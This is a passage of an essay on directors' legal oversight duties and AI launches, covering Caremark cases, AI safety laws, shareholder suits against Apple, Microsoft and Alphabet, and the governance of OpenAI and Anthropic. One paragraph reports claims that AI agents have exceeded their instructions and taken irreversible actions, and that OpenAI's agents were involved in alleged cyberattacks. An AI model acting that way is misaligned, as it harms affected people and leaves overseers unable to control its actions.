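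After the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe and treated the accident largely as a public relations problem. Zurn considered the crash a red flag they had ignored. She also pointed to public statements in which the board took credit for safety work it hadn't done, which suggested that the directors knew what they should have been doing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, but she didn't accept a regulator's approval as a substitute for the board's supervision.

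The directors settled that November for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, so the court never decided whether the allegations were true. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, minus legal fees and expenses. The settlement was one of the largest ever in a derivative suit, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), but it was only about 1% of what the crashes cost Boeing.

Boeing also agreed to change how it supervised safety. It promised an ombudsperson program for its engineers who work on the FAA's behalf, The Columbian reported. Zurn listed other changes in a later ruling, *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), including a board committee on aerospace safety, separate people as chief executive and chair, and at least three directors who knew about aviation, engineering or product safety.

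### Caremark and Marchand

The funds relied on the oversight duty, which Chancellor William Allen had set out in 1996. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders sued the directors for not preventing this. In approving a settlement, Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they receive information about the company's legal compliance. But he called a claim that they had failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

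In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach the duty in two ways. They can fail to set up any system for reporting serious risks to the board, or they can set one up and then knowingly ignore it. Either way, gross negligence isn't enough, and shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. But bad faith is a breach of loyalty, so charter clauses don't protect directors from liability for it.

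These claims usually fail because shareholders have to give detailed facts about what the directors knew before they can question anyone under oath, often using only the records the company has handed over. Large companies nearly always have some reporting system, and it is hard to prove that directors deliberately ignored its reports.

The Delaware Supreme Court made the duty somewhat more demanding in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A shareholder had sued Blue Bell's directors after listeria in the company's ice cream sickened many people and killed three. A lower court dismissed the suit, but Chief Justice Leo Strine, writing for a unanimous court, reversed the dismissal. According to JD Supra, Blue Bell's managers had told the board about "operational issues" and decided for themselves whether to include food safety.

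Blue Bell's compliance with food regulations didn't protect its directors. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that a company can nominally comply with regulations while its board has no way to monitor safety. Food safety is what lawyers call a "mission critical" risk for an ice cream company, because the company can't survive unless people trust that its product is safe to eat. Strine therefore expected the directors to make a real effort to stay informed about it.

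### The second Boeing suit

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX about 15,000 feet above Oregon. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and hadn't put them back. Eight people had minor injuries. Shareholders again sued over the board's oversight of safety, and in August 2026 Zurn, who had recently joined the Delaware Supreme Court, dismissed the case.

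| | Suit over the two crashes | Suit over the door plug |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at board meetings | No regular discussion | On the agenda at every meeting |
| Board safety committee | None before the crashes | Met at least 23 times in two and a half years |
| Response to warnings | Accepted management's assurances | Received reports on problems and on efforts to fix them |
| Result | Main claim survived, then settled | Dismissed |

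The shareholders' complaint included 95 pages of warnings that the board had received. Zurn considered them "yellow flags" at most, and she agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." To count as a red flag, a warning had to alert the directors to lawbreaking by the company or serious trouble ahead, and it had to concern the kind of problem that later did the damage.

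Zurn gave the directors a lot of credit for trying. In 2023 they heard that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that efforts to stop this hadn't meaningfully helped. She didn't think the directors had ignored the warning, because managers were investigating the causes and adding training.

Lawyers have drawn different lessons from the ruling. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, treats it as narrower than other recent oversight decisions. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) calls it "a practical roadmap" for boards and advises them to assign clear responsibility for each critical risk and keep records of how they responded. That advice is sensible, though a board could follow it mainly to build a defence.

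The part of the ruling most relevant to AI concerns speed. The shareholders said Boeing's directors had approved production targets that the company couldn't meet safely or legally. Zurn answered that production targets are business decisions, which courts presume directors make in good faith. Boeing's willingness to wait helped the directors. In late 2022, after reporting problems with staffing, quality and suppliers, managers postponed the goal of building 737 MAXs at a rate of 38 a month from the end of that year to the middle of 2023.

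The oversight duty requires directors to pay attention to safety, but it doesn't set the company's pace. A board that watches safety closely can still choose a demanding schedule or postpone one, and in this case the delays were evidence of good faith.

### Citigroup and the limits of the duty

In 2009 William Chandler, who decided the craigslist case the following year, dismissed oversight claims against directors of Citigroup. Shareholders said the directors had ignored signs of trouble in the housing market before the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. Chandler wrote that monitoring business risk is "fundamentally different" from monitoring fraud or lawbreaking. A bank makes money by taking risks, and a judge looking back after a loss can't easily tell whether a bad decision or bad luck caused it.

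A more recent case, involving the software company SolarWinds, is closer to AI. Hackers slipped malicious code into an update of its network software, and thousands of customers installed it. Shareholders sued the directors, and a Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022. He reasoned that how much effort a company should put into stopping criminals is a question of business risk, unless a law sets a standard. He allowed that directors might be liable in an extreme case, but no Delaware court had ever held directors liable just for failing to monitor business risk.

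Cybersecurity was central to SolarWinds, whose customers gave its software access to their networks. The decision weakens the hope that the oversight duty will slow down AI companies, because a court may not make directors monitor a risk even if it is vital to their company.

This limit is still somewhat uncertain. In her 2026 ruling, Zurn quoted one earlier decision that requires obvious violations of law and another that covers a company "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma." The second phrase might cover a legal launch that directors knew was likely to be disastrous. A shareholder could make that argument about an AI model, though the case would be hard to win.

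### Model safety at an AI partner

Lawyers at Akerman wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that no final Delaware decision had yet applied *Caremark* to failures in governing AI. Anyone applying it to a company in an AI partnership has to reason from cases about ice cream, airplanes and software. A Washington court judging Microsoft's directors wouldn't be bound by those rulings.

Model safety is surely mission critical for a lab such as OpenAI, which sells little except access to its models. This is less obvious for the labs' partners. Amazon could stop selling Anthropic's models and still have its shops and most of its cloud business. Microsoft would have more trouble dropping OpenAI, because it has built OpenAI's technology into its office software and owns a large stake in the company. For model safety to count as mission critical, Microsoft doesn't need to depend on AI as completely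 as Blue Bell depended on ice cream. Boeing also made satellites and military equipment, but airplane safety still counted as mission critical.

Microsoft's directors would therefore be unwise to leave model safety entirely to managers. But a shareholder who sued them would also have to show that they had neglected a legal duty, or a danger as clear as the one revealed by the first 737 MAX crash.

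### The AI safety laws that a board must monitor

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train the largest AI models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

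The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. New York has passed a law similar to California's, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

These laws mostly apply to the company that develops a model, so they give OpenAI's directors more to monitor than Microsoft's. A partner that trains its own large models has to comply for those models. Alphabet, for example, invests in Anthropic but also develops Gemini. A partner that only resells a lab's model has few such duties, although ordinary privacy and false advertising laws still apply to it.

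Neither California nor the European Union requires a developer to get permission before launching a model. But California's law can make a company's own promise legally binding. If a large developer's published plan says it will run a certain test before launch, and the developer launches without running it, it may have broken the law. Its directors could then no longer treat the missing test as an ordinary business risk.

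### What would count as an ignored warning

A report to directors that chatbots sometimes make things up would be a yellow flag, and a safety team's request for another month probably would be too. The clearest red flag would be written notice that a model hadn't passed a test required by the company's published plan and that managers intended to launch it anyway. Directors who read the notice and did nothing would be in serious legal trouble, but they probably wouldn't be if they ordered a fix and it failed.

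Shareholders would find it hard to base an oversight claim on Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 in India, because the joint safety review was voluntary and Microsoft's directors may not have known that anyone had skipped it.

Microsoft's directors received a more public warning on November 16, 2026, when California sued OpenAI. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about safety. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents, including one in July connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

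The allegations concern OpenAI's conduct, not Microsoft's, so they don't show that Microsoft has broken any law. But it would be odd if Microsoft's directors didn't ask whether the same weaknesses affect products Microsoft sells. If they asked, and made sure managers dealt with any problems, a later oversight claim would probably fail.

Blycha and colleagues would expect more of directors than Delaware law does. They argue that because AI agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, further harm of this kind is foreseeable. In their view, a responsible director couldn't approve an agent unless its authority was limited and could be revoked. They draw heavily on Australian and British law and hold directors responsible for what directors ought to know. A Delaware oversight claim depends on what directors actually knew, so a director could fall well short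 of the standard Blycha and colleagues propose without breaching the Delaware duty.

The derivative suit against Alphabet's directors over AI training data and voiceprints shows how shareholders' lawyers have adapted to these limits. Phil Rosen filed it on November 11, 2026, against 13 directors and officers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), he accuses them of "an unlawful business strategy" that relied on pirated data and hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech. He also connects these legal risks to $169.6 billion that Alphabet spent buying back its own shares (Rijo, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, 2026).

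Rosen hasn't proved any of this, but copyright and privacy laws give him specific violations to allege. He would struggle to find any if his complaint were that Google had launched Gemini too early. A law requiring particular safety tests before launch would make a suit over an early launch much easier to bring, without any change to directors' duties.

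## Shareholder lawsuits over AI at Apple and Microsoft

In March 2025, Apple indefinitely postponed AI features for Siri, its voice assistant, that it had promised for the previous fall. Google and OpenAI already had far more capable assistants on the market. Shareholders sued over what Apple had told them about its progress, but they didn't claim that it had a duty to ship sooner. If directors had a legal duty to race, Apple's directors would be obvious targets for such a claim.

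Microsoft's shareholders have brought derivative suits and a securities class action over AI. Only the derivative suits allege a breach of fiduciary duty. In a securities class action, investors claim that false or missing information distorted the share price and seek compensation for their own losses.

| Suit | What the shareholders allege | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Class action against Apple | Apple misled investors about Siri and the App Store | Apple asked for dismissal in February 2026, with no ruling reported since |
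| Class action against Microsoft | Microsoft misled investors about its AI products and spending | The court appointed lead lawyers in September 2026 |
| Derivative suits by Eric Anderson and the Gusinsky trust | Microsoft's leaders had it train AI on unlicensed works and approved false statements | The court has combined them |
| Derivative suit by Katelyn Gray | Similar claims about copyright | Filed by September 2026 and likely to join the other two |

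No court has decided whether any of these allegations are true.

### Apple's promises about Siri

Apple announced the new Siri on June 10, 2024, at its annual conference for developers. According to *Apple, Inc*, a case summary by the shareholders' lawyers, Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, the market had been pressing Apple for a major AI announcement. Apple said the features would arrive with the iPhone 16 that fall. The lawyers allege that Apple barely had a working prototype, and that its demonstration used video mock-ups of technology that didn't exist.

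After Apple postponed the features, Morgan Stanley downgraded the company's shares, and their price fell sharply. The bank cited a consumer survey suggesting that the delay would discourage people from upgrading to the iPhone 16.

A shareholder sued Apple over Siri in June 2025. The following month, Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025) accused Apple of misleading investors about the App Store, where a court had ordered it to let developers steer customers to other ways of paying. The consolidated complaint of January 2026 covers both subjects. South Korea's National Pension Service, which manages close to $1 trillion, leads the case. Firstpost put investors' losses at potentially hundreds of billions of dollars, but it is hard to tell how much of that relates to AI because the case also includes the App Store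 claims.

Apple argues that nobody has shown that its executives knew in 2024 how long the delay would be. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* quotes Apple saying that the pension fund takes "a massive and unsupported leap" in blaming fraud for temporary drops in the share price.

To win, the shareholders would have to prove that Apple made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They say the truth came out partly through Apple's announcement of the delay. If Apple had admitted in June 2024 that the new Siri was years away, its shares might well have fallen that day, but investors would have had little to sue over.

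Market pressure seems to have affected what Apple announced more than what it released. If the plaintiffs are right, Apple promised features it couldn't yet build. But it didn't release an unfinished version of Siri.

### The fall in Microsoft's shares

Microsoft reported its results for the last quarter of 2025 on January 28, 2026, and its shares fell 10% the next day. Reuters' *Microsoft sued by shareholders over expenses, cloud business, AI* (2026) put the loss of market value at about $357 billion and called the drop the company's biggest one-day decline in nearly six years. On June 12, a Michigan pension fund for police officers and firefighters sued Microsoft on behalf of everyone who had bought its shares between May 1, 2025, and the day of the results.

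The fund's complaint, Keller Rohrback's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), describes three disappointments. Growth had slowed at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, mainly because Microsoft had diverted computing power to AI research and to Copilot, its AI assistant. Microsoft had spent $37.5 billion in the quarter on data centers and other long-term assets, about $3 billion more than analysts expected. It had also sold only 15 million Copilot subscriptions, about one for every 30 of the more than 450 million business users of its Microsoft 365 software.

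The complaint also says that Azure's growth fell below analysts' expectations, but Reuters reported that the growth of 39% had met their forecasts.

Microsoft's executives had sounded much more optimistic over the previous nine months. Nadella told investors that the company was winning customers with "best-in-class AI capabilities." Jared Spataro, who ran marketing for Microsoft's workplace AI, said 70% of the Fortune 500 companies were using Copilot "in a pretty extensive way." The pension fund alleges that the executives hid serious problems with Copilot, and that Microsoft's own AI model ranked well below competitors' models on several tests. It cites Nadella's sale of more than $75 million of Microsoft shares, at prices above $500 a share, as evidence that he knew. Microsoft says the claims are "without merit."

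The complaint faults Microsoft for not telling investors that it was falling behind and that catching up would be expensive. According to The D&O Diary, Microsoft allegedly concealed, among other facts, that it needed to spend billions more and take computing power away from profitable Azure customers to make Copilot competitive. So part of the fund's objection is that Microsoft was racing at great expense without admitting it.

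Microsoft's warnings to investors also undermine the fiduciary defence. In a regulatory filing quoted in the complaint, Microsoft said that inadequate AI development or deployment could "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society" and put people off its products. The fund thinks Microsoft presented problems that had already happened as possibilities. But the warning also shows that Microsoft recognized that careless deployment could hurt its business, which a board could cite as a reason to wait.

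The court appointed Labaton Keller Sucharow lead counsel on September 8, according to the firm's *In re Microsoft Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026). The case is still in its early stages.

### The derivative suits against Microsoft's leaders

On June 30, 2026, Eric Anderson, a Microsoft shareholder, sued 14 of its directors and officers in federal court in Seattle. His *Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), written by Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, repeats much of the pension fund's account of Copilot. It also alleges that Microsoft's leaders had the company train AI on copyrighted works without permission, partly through its work with OpenAI, while assuring shareholders that it followed copyright law.

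Anderson relies on the oversight duty from *Caremark*. He calls copyright "mission critical" for a software company, because Microsoft's own products would be worth little if anyone could copy them. He says the directors ignored red flags, including lawsuits that authors and publishers began filing in 2023. He also cites a June 2025 ruling against Anthropic, in which Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books could be legal but that keeping a library of millions of pirated ones was not.

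The ruling is a weaker warning than Anderson suggests, because it concerned another company's library and partly favored AI developers. The suits against Microsoft are more relevant, but they are still only accusations. Anderson's best evidence may be Microsoft's statement to shareholders that its board "maintains direct oversight over AI strategy risk." After saying that, directors will find it harder to claim that they weren't informed.

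He wants damages paid to Microsoft and an order for a board-level system to monitor compliance with copyright and other intellectual property laws. Neither would speed up Microsoft's AI work, which would probably slow down if the company had to check the rights to its training data more carefully.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks copyright suits against AI companies, reported that Anderson's lawyers later filed a similar case for the Vladimir Gusinsky Revocable Trust. In September, the blog's *Katelyn Gray sues Satya Nadella, Microsoft in 3rd copyright shareholder derivative suit* (2026) said that Judge Barbara Rothstein was presiding over the two combined cases and would probably get Gray's as well.

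In August, Law360 reported on a shareholder's complaint, probably the Gusinsky suit, which alleged that Microsoft's leaders had routinely praised its AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while the company "fell behind other AI developers" and violated copyright law. The shareholder was objecting to the praise, not the falling behind, so this was not the kind of suit that the fiduciary defence predicts.

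### Suits over moving too slowly

None of these suits claims that directors breached their fiduciary duty by moving too slowly on AI. The recent derivative suit against Alphabet's directors does not either; it accuses them of ignoring legal warnings. The D&O Diary (2026) reported that a shareholder sued Adobe's board in April 2026 with allegations similar to Anderson's.

A shareholder may still have sued over a company moving too slowly on AI, since a small case in a state court can go unnoticed. Shareholders can also skip court and demand that the board take action. The lack of known suits does not show that shareholders are happy to wait, because lawyers who are paid only if they win have little reason to bring a claim that the business judgment rule would probably defeat.

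The D&O Diary calls the Anderson case a "follow-on" suit, in which shareholders blame the board for a legal problem the company already has, in this case over copyright. Delaying a model to finish testing it doesn't create such a problem unless the company also breaks a contract or misleads somebody.

Shareholders can also sue when a company spends heavily to keep up. In February 2026 investors sued Oracle, one of OpenAI's suppliers of computing power, partly over Oracle's enormous spending on AI infrastructure.

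### Pressure from the share price

An executive who feels forced to race could still reasonably argue from these cases that staying ahead lowers the risk of being sued. A company that falls behind may lose customers, which lowers its share price, and Reuters notes that shareholders commonly sue for fraud after unexpected price drops. Even a weak suit costs money and takes up executives' time.

This is partly true, but to win such a suit, shareholders need to show a misleading statement, not just a falling share price. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the rule investors commonly use in these cases, which prohibits misleading statements. A company still can't leave out facts if the omission makes its other statements misleading. A partner that delays a launch can protect itself fairly well by disclosing the delay and not boasting about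 the product in the meantime.

If a company admits that it is behind in AI, its share price may fall immediately, and no court will make up the loss.

Investors' wishes can also be hard to satisfy. In February 2026, analysts at Melius Research, quoted in the Keller Rohrback complaint, said Microsoft was in a "no-win situation." They expected that as rivals' assistants improved, Microsoft would look further behind and have to spend more on its own assistant, Copilot, using computing power it could otherwise have sold through Azure. Putting even more into Copilot in 2025 might have increased subscriptions, but it would have left Azure with less capacity to sell and raised spending further.

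In April, after its shares had fallen, Microsoft raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to $190 billion, $37 billion more than analysts expected, according to the complaint. Whether or not that was wise, Microsoft's managers evidently felt free to do something investors hadn't asked for.

### Pay, votes and activist investors

Pay gives executives a more personal reason to care about the share price. Nadella received $96.5 million for the 2025 financial year, of which $84.2 million was stock and $2.5 million was salary. A 10% fall like January's would cut the value of that much stock by about $8.4 million, more than three times his salary. Microsoft also rated his performance highly that year, partly for "thoughtful leadership" in advancing AI, according to the Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy complaint.

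Fiduciary duty doesn't require Microsoft to pay Nadella this way. Boards have wide freedom in setting pay, and Microsoft's board could tie more of his pay to safety or make him hold his shares for longer. If his pay gives him a reason to hurry, the directors who designed it share the responsibility.

Shareholders also elect the directors, every year in Microsoft's case. They can vote out a board they consider too slow without proving wrongdoing. That vote is probably a more serious threat to a cautious director than a lawsuit.

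But shareholders don't always press for speed. At Microsoft's annual meetings in 2024 and 2025, shareholders made several proposals for reports on risks from AI, including how the company obtained its training data. Microsoft's directors recommended voting against them, saying its existing policies and reports were enough. Such proposals often come from small shareholders or campaign groups, so they are weak evidence of what the largest investors want. Those investors can contact the company directly. Microsoft said it had approached holders of more than 35% of its shares in the 2025 financial year to discuss its AI training practices.

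Activist investors buy a stake in a company and campaign for it to change, sometimes by proposing their own directors. A small stake can be enough. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02% of the shares, because large funds supported its argument that Exxon needed a better plan for the shift away from fossil fuels. An activist could campaign similarly for faster AI launches, but it could also demand less spending, as the investment firm Altimeter did in October 2022 when it publicly urged Meta to cut its capital spending by at least $5 billion a year and limit its investment in virtual worlds.

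Outside shareholders are less able to vote out the board at Alphabet, because founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Alphabet still hurried to announce Bard, so it probably wasn't acting mainly out of fear of losing a board election.

A director who loses an election for being too cautious hasn't broken the law and doesn't owe anyone damages. Shareholders can replace a director for almost any reason, including that they want a faster launch. Until they do, the existing directors can lawfully decide to wait. Fear of losing the position may explain why a director gave in to pressure to launch, and whether it also lessens the blame is a moral question. But a director who gave in for that reason should say so, and not claim that the law required the launch.

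## OpenAI and Anthropic: what the labs' own directors owe

A partner's directors can't order a lab to launch as fast as possible, because the lab's own board decides when to release its models and owes its duties to the lab. A Delaware law also requires directors at OpenAI and Anthropic to weigh other people's interests alongside their investors'.

A partner that owns shares in a lab is one of those investors, but the lab's directors owe it nothing in its role as a supplier or competitor. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, notes that Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell rival AI. If an early launch would help Amazon's cloud business but not Anthropic, Anthropic's directors have no duty to agree to it.

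### Delaware's law on public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation, a form Delaware created in 2013, must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. The statute doesn't rank these interests or set weights for them.

That solves the hardest problem an ordinary Delaware board could face after the craigslist ruling. The board of a public benefit corporation could admit that a delay would cost shareholders money, even in the long run, and still have done its duty if it had weighed their loss. But it could also fulfill that duty by weighing the same interests and deciding to launch early.

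Courts would rarely interfere with either decision. Under the statute, directors meet the balancing duty if they are informed and disinterested and their decision isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Unless the charter says otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest but gets the balance wrong hasn't acted in bad faith, so a charter clause can protect that director from paying damages.

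Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's threshold therefore fell greatly when it went public in November 2026. Lichtenberg valued Amazon's and Google's combined stake of about 28% at more than $300 billion, so 2% of the company was worth over $20 billion. At the price of $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) announced for its initial public offering (IPO), the $2 million threshold would be about 24,100 shares.

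The public can't sue under this law. A stockholder could complain that the board had neglected the public, but few would have a financial reason to. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, reports that scholars doubt the law can hold directors accountable if they "sell out the stakeholders." These scholars also call this corporate form nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary corporations who consider other people's interests.

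The scholars are mostly right about a launch date, but corporate form matters more when a company is for sale. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk would be a bad owner for a public forum, but in Gadinis's view his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty. The board of a public benefit corporation would have had more freedom to refuse.

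### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Since the October 2025 restructuring, that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the company that develops and sells the models. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board. Those percentages date from the restructuring, and both are probably somewhat smaller now because OpenAI has since sold new shares.

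| Holder | Economic stake | Power over the lab's board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI | Appoints and can remove the directors |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI | Appoints nobody |
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic, or 23.8% if it converts all its notes | Generally no vote |
| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic | Generally no vote |
| Anthropic's founders, through one special share | None from that share | 50.1% of the vote on the minority of seats |
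| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects most of Anthropic's directors |

OpenAI's restructuring needed the acceptance of the two state attorneys general who oversee charities in Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. They agreed not to oppose it in return for safety commitments. The most important one for the fiduciary defence is that when the company's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

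This commitment goes well beyond Delaware's statute, which requires directors to balance those interests. An OpenAI director who approved a risky launch because investors needed it would break the company's commitment. The foundation's safety and security committee can also require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds.

The weak point is deciding what counts as a safety question. A launch date affects both safety and revenue, and an executive who wants to hurry has a reason to call the date a business matter. Mira Murati described much the same problem under the old structure when she testified that Altman had wrongly told her a model could skip the safety board.

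The foundation's directors, who oversee the company, aren't very separate from it either. When the new structure began, all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's value. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives that figure for the end of 2025, a year in which the foundation made about $41 million in grants. A long delay that reduced OpenAI's value would leave the foundation with less to give away, so its directors might sincerely see faster growth as part of their charitable work.

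### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than a nonprofit parent, elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's board. It does so through a special class of stock that pays it nothing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested experts in subjects such as AI safety and national security.

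The founders hold a different special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, including electing the directors the trust doesn't choose. Partners mostly hold Class N stock, which has the same financial rights as ordinary shares but generally no vote. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), seven chip and cloud suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of Class N stock.

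Amazon can't vote out Anthropic's directors for being slow because its shares carry no vote, though they gain one if Amazon sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon also might not want a reckless launch, because its notes convert at about $2 or $5 a share, which gives it a huge gain to protect.

The trust has a weakness of its own. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that, according to Anthropic's legal advisers, only the company and groups of long-standing stockholders can sue the trustees. They might sue trustees for damaging the business, but probably not for letting Anthropic launch something dangerous and profitable.

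In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, reads the filing closely and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The second criticism is a judgment about the trustees, and those with little background in AI could still listen to people who have more. The first is more serious because the employees own shares that a delay might make less valuable.

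Anthropic's public language suggests that its mission comes first, but the filing's cover page commits directors only to "balance" the mission against the interests of investors and of people the company affects. On paper, OpenAI's directors therefore face a stricter rule on safety than the statute imposes on Anthropic's. The filing does warn investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

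Investors can't easily tell from this how much profit the board would give up. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly." Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

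### Refusing a partner

Suppose Amazon asked Anthropic to release a model in March, and Anthropic's safety team wanted to wait until June. The directors could refuse. Amazon can't vote to replace them, and although it owns enough stock to sue over how they balanced stockholders' financial interests against other interests, it would have to show that no sensible person would have waited. OpenAI's directors could refuse the same request from Microsoft with no more risk, and on safety questions they would have to ignore Microsoft's financial interest as a stockholder.

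A partner can still decide whether to provide more money, and the labs have agreed to financing that depends on results. In February 2026 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. The other $35 billion depended on conditions that the companies didn't specify in their announcement. *The Information* reported that those conditions included OpenAI holding an IPO or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI).

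If that report is right, 70% of the investment depended on events that OpenAI could try to bring about sooner. The IPO condition gives OpenAI a reason to show investors fast growth. The AGI condition is more worrying, since it would reward the lab for reaching the most dangerous stage of its work. In June, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had confidentially submitted paperwork for an IPO but hadn't decided on timing.

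Anthropic has accepted similar terms. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. *Anthropic's S-1*, by the investor platform Augment, says that some of the $33 billion Amazon may provide also depends on milestones, but doesn't specify them.

A lab that misses a milestone may lose the payment tied to it, but its directors haven't breached a duty by missing it. They agreed to the condition, and they can decide that the next payment isn't worth an unsafe launch. The partner also chose the condition, and while Google's duty to its shareholders may explain why it wanted some protection for $30 billion, it could have asked for a safety milestone as well as a revenue target.

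Debt creates a different kind of pressure. Notes from the chipmaker Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent, and the interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion at 9% interest. Broadcom couldn't order a launch, but Anthropic would need much more revenue by the time it had to repay.

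Control of computing power may give partners more influence than any contract. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. He said this before OpenAI could freely use other cloud providers. Microsoft also has a lot to lose from a quarrel. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue between July and September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

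Anthropic is in a stronger position than OpenAI was in 2023, since it buys from several suppliers and has far more cash. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in October, and its sale of new shares the next month raised about $79 billion before fees. Losing Google's $30 billion would hurt Anthropic but wouldn't ruin it. But Mowshowitz also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly four times its October cash and the share sale combined. Anthropic can afford to refuse one partner for three months, but it probably couldn't afford to stop growing for three years.

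### The "superstakeholder" argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from the wrong people. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" to describe how public companies gradually lose their social commitments. A buyer who cares only about profit can offer more for the shares, so directors who want to keep control run the company for profit alone. Directors also drift because they wrongly believe they have a fiduciary duty to maximize shareholder value. If Hart and Zingales are right, belief in this duty can cause some of the behavior it is used to excuse.

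OpenAI and Anthropic were private when the chapter appeared, so they did not face pressure from a large group of outside shareholders. The chapter says the danger came from "superstakeholders," meaning employees and suppliers who own a large share of future profits and can cripple the lab by leaving. An ordinary salaried employee or a supplier awaiting payment tends to want a stable company. Owning shares that might multiply in value makes a riskier strategy more attractive to either one.

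The chapter's main evidence is the pressure from employees and Microsoft that brought Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023. A sale of employees' shares was being arranged at the time. After the board fired Altman, some outside investors considered valuing their stakes at zero. Most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats. The share sale closed the following February and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

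The chapter says it "can only speculate" about why this happened. Helen Toner's later testimony about Microsoft's job offers supports its account of who had power but is weaker evidence about motive. Employees may have been loyal to Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. The dispute also wasn't over a launch date. Employees can also press for caution, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI over safety.

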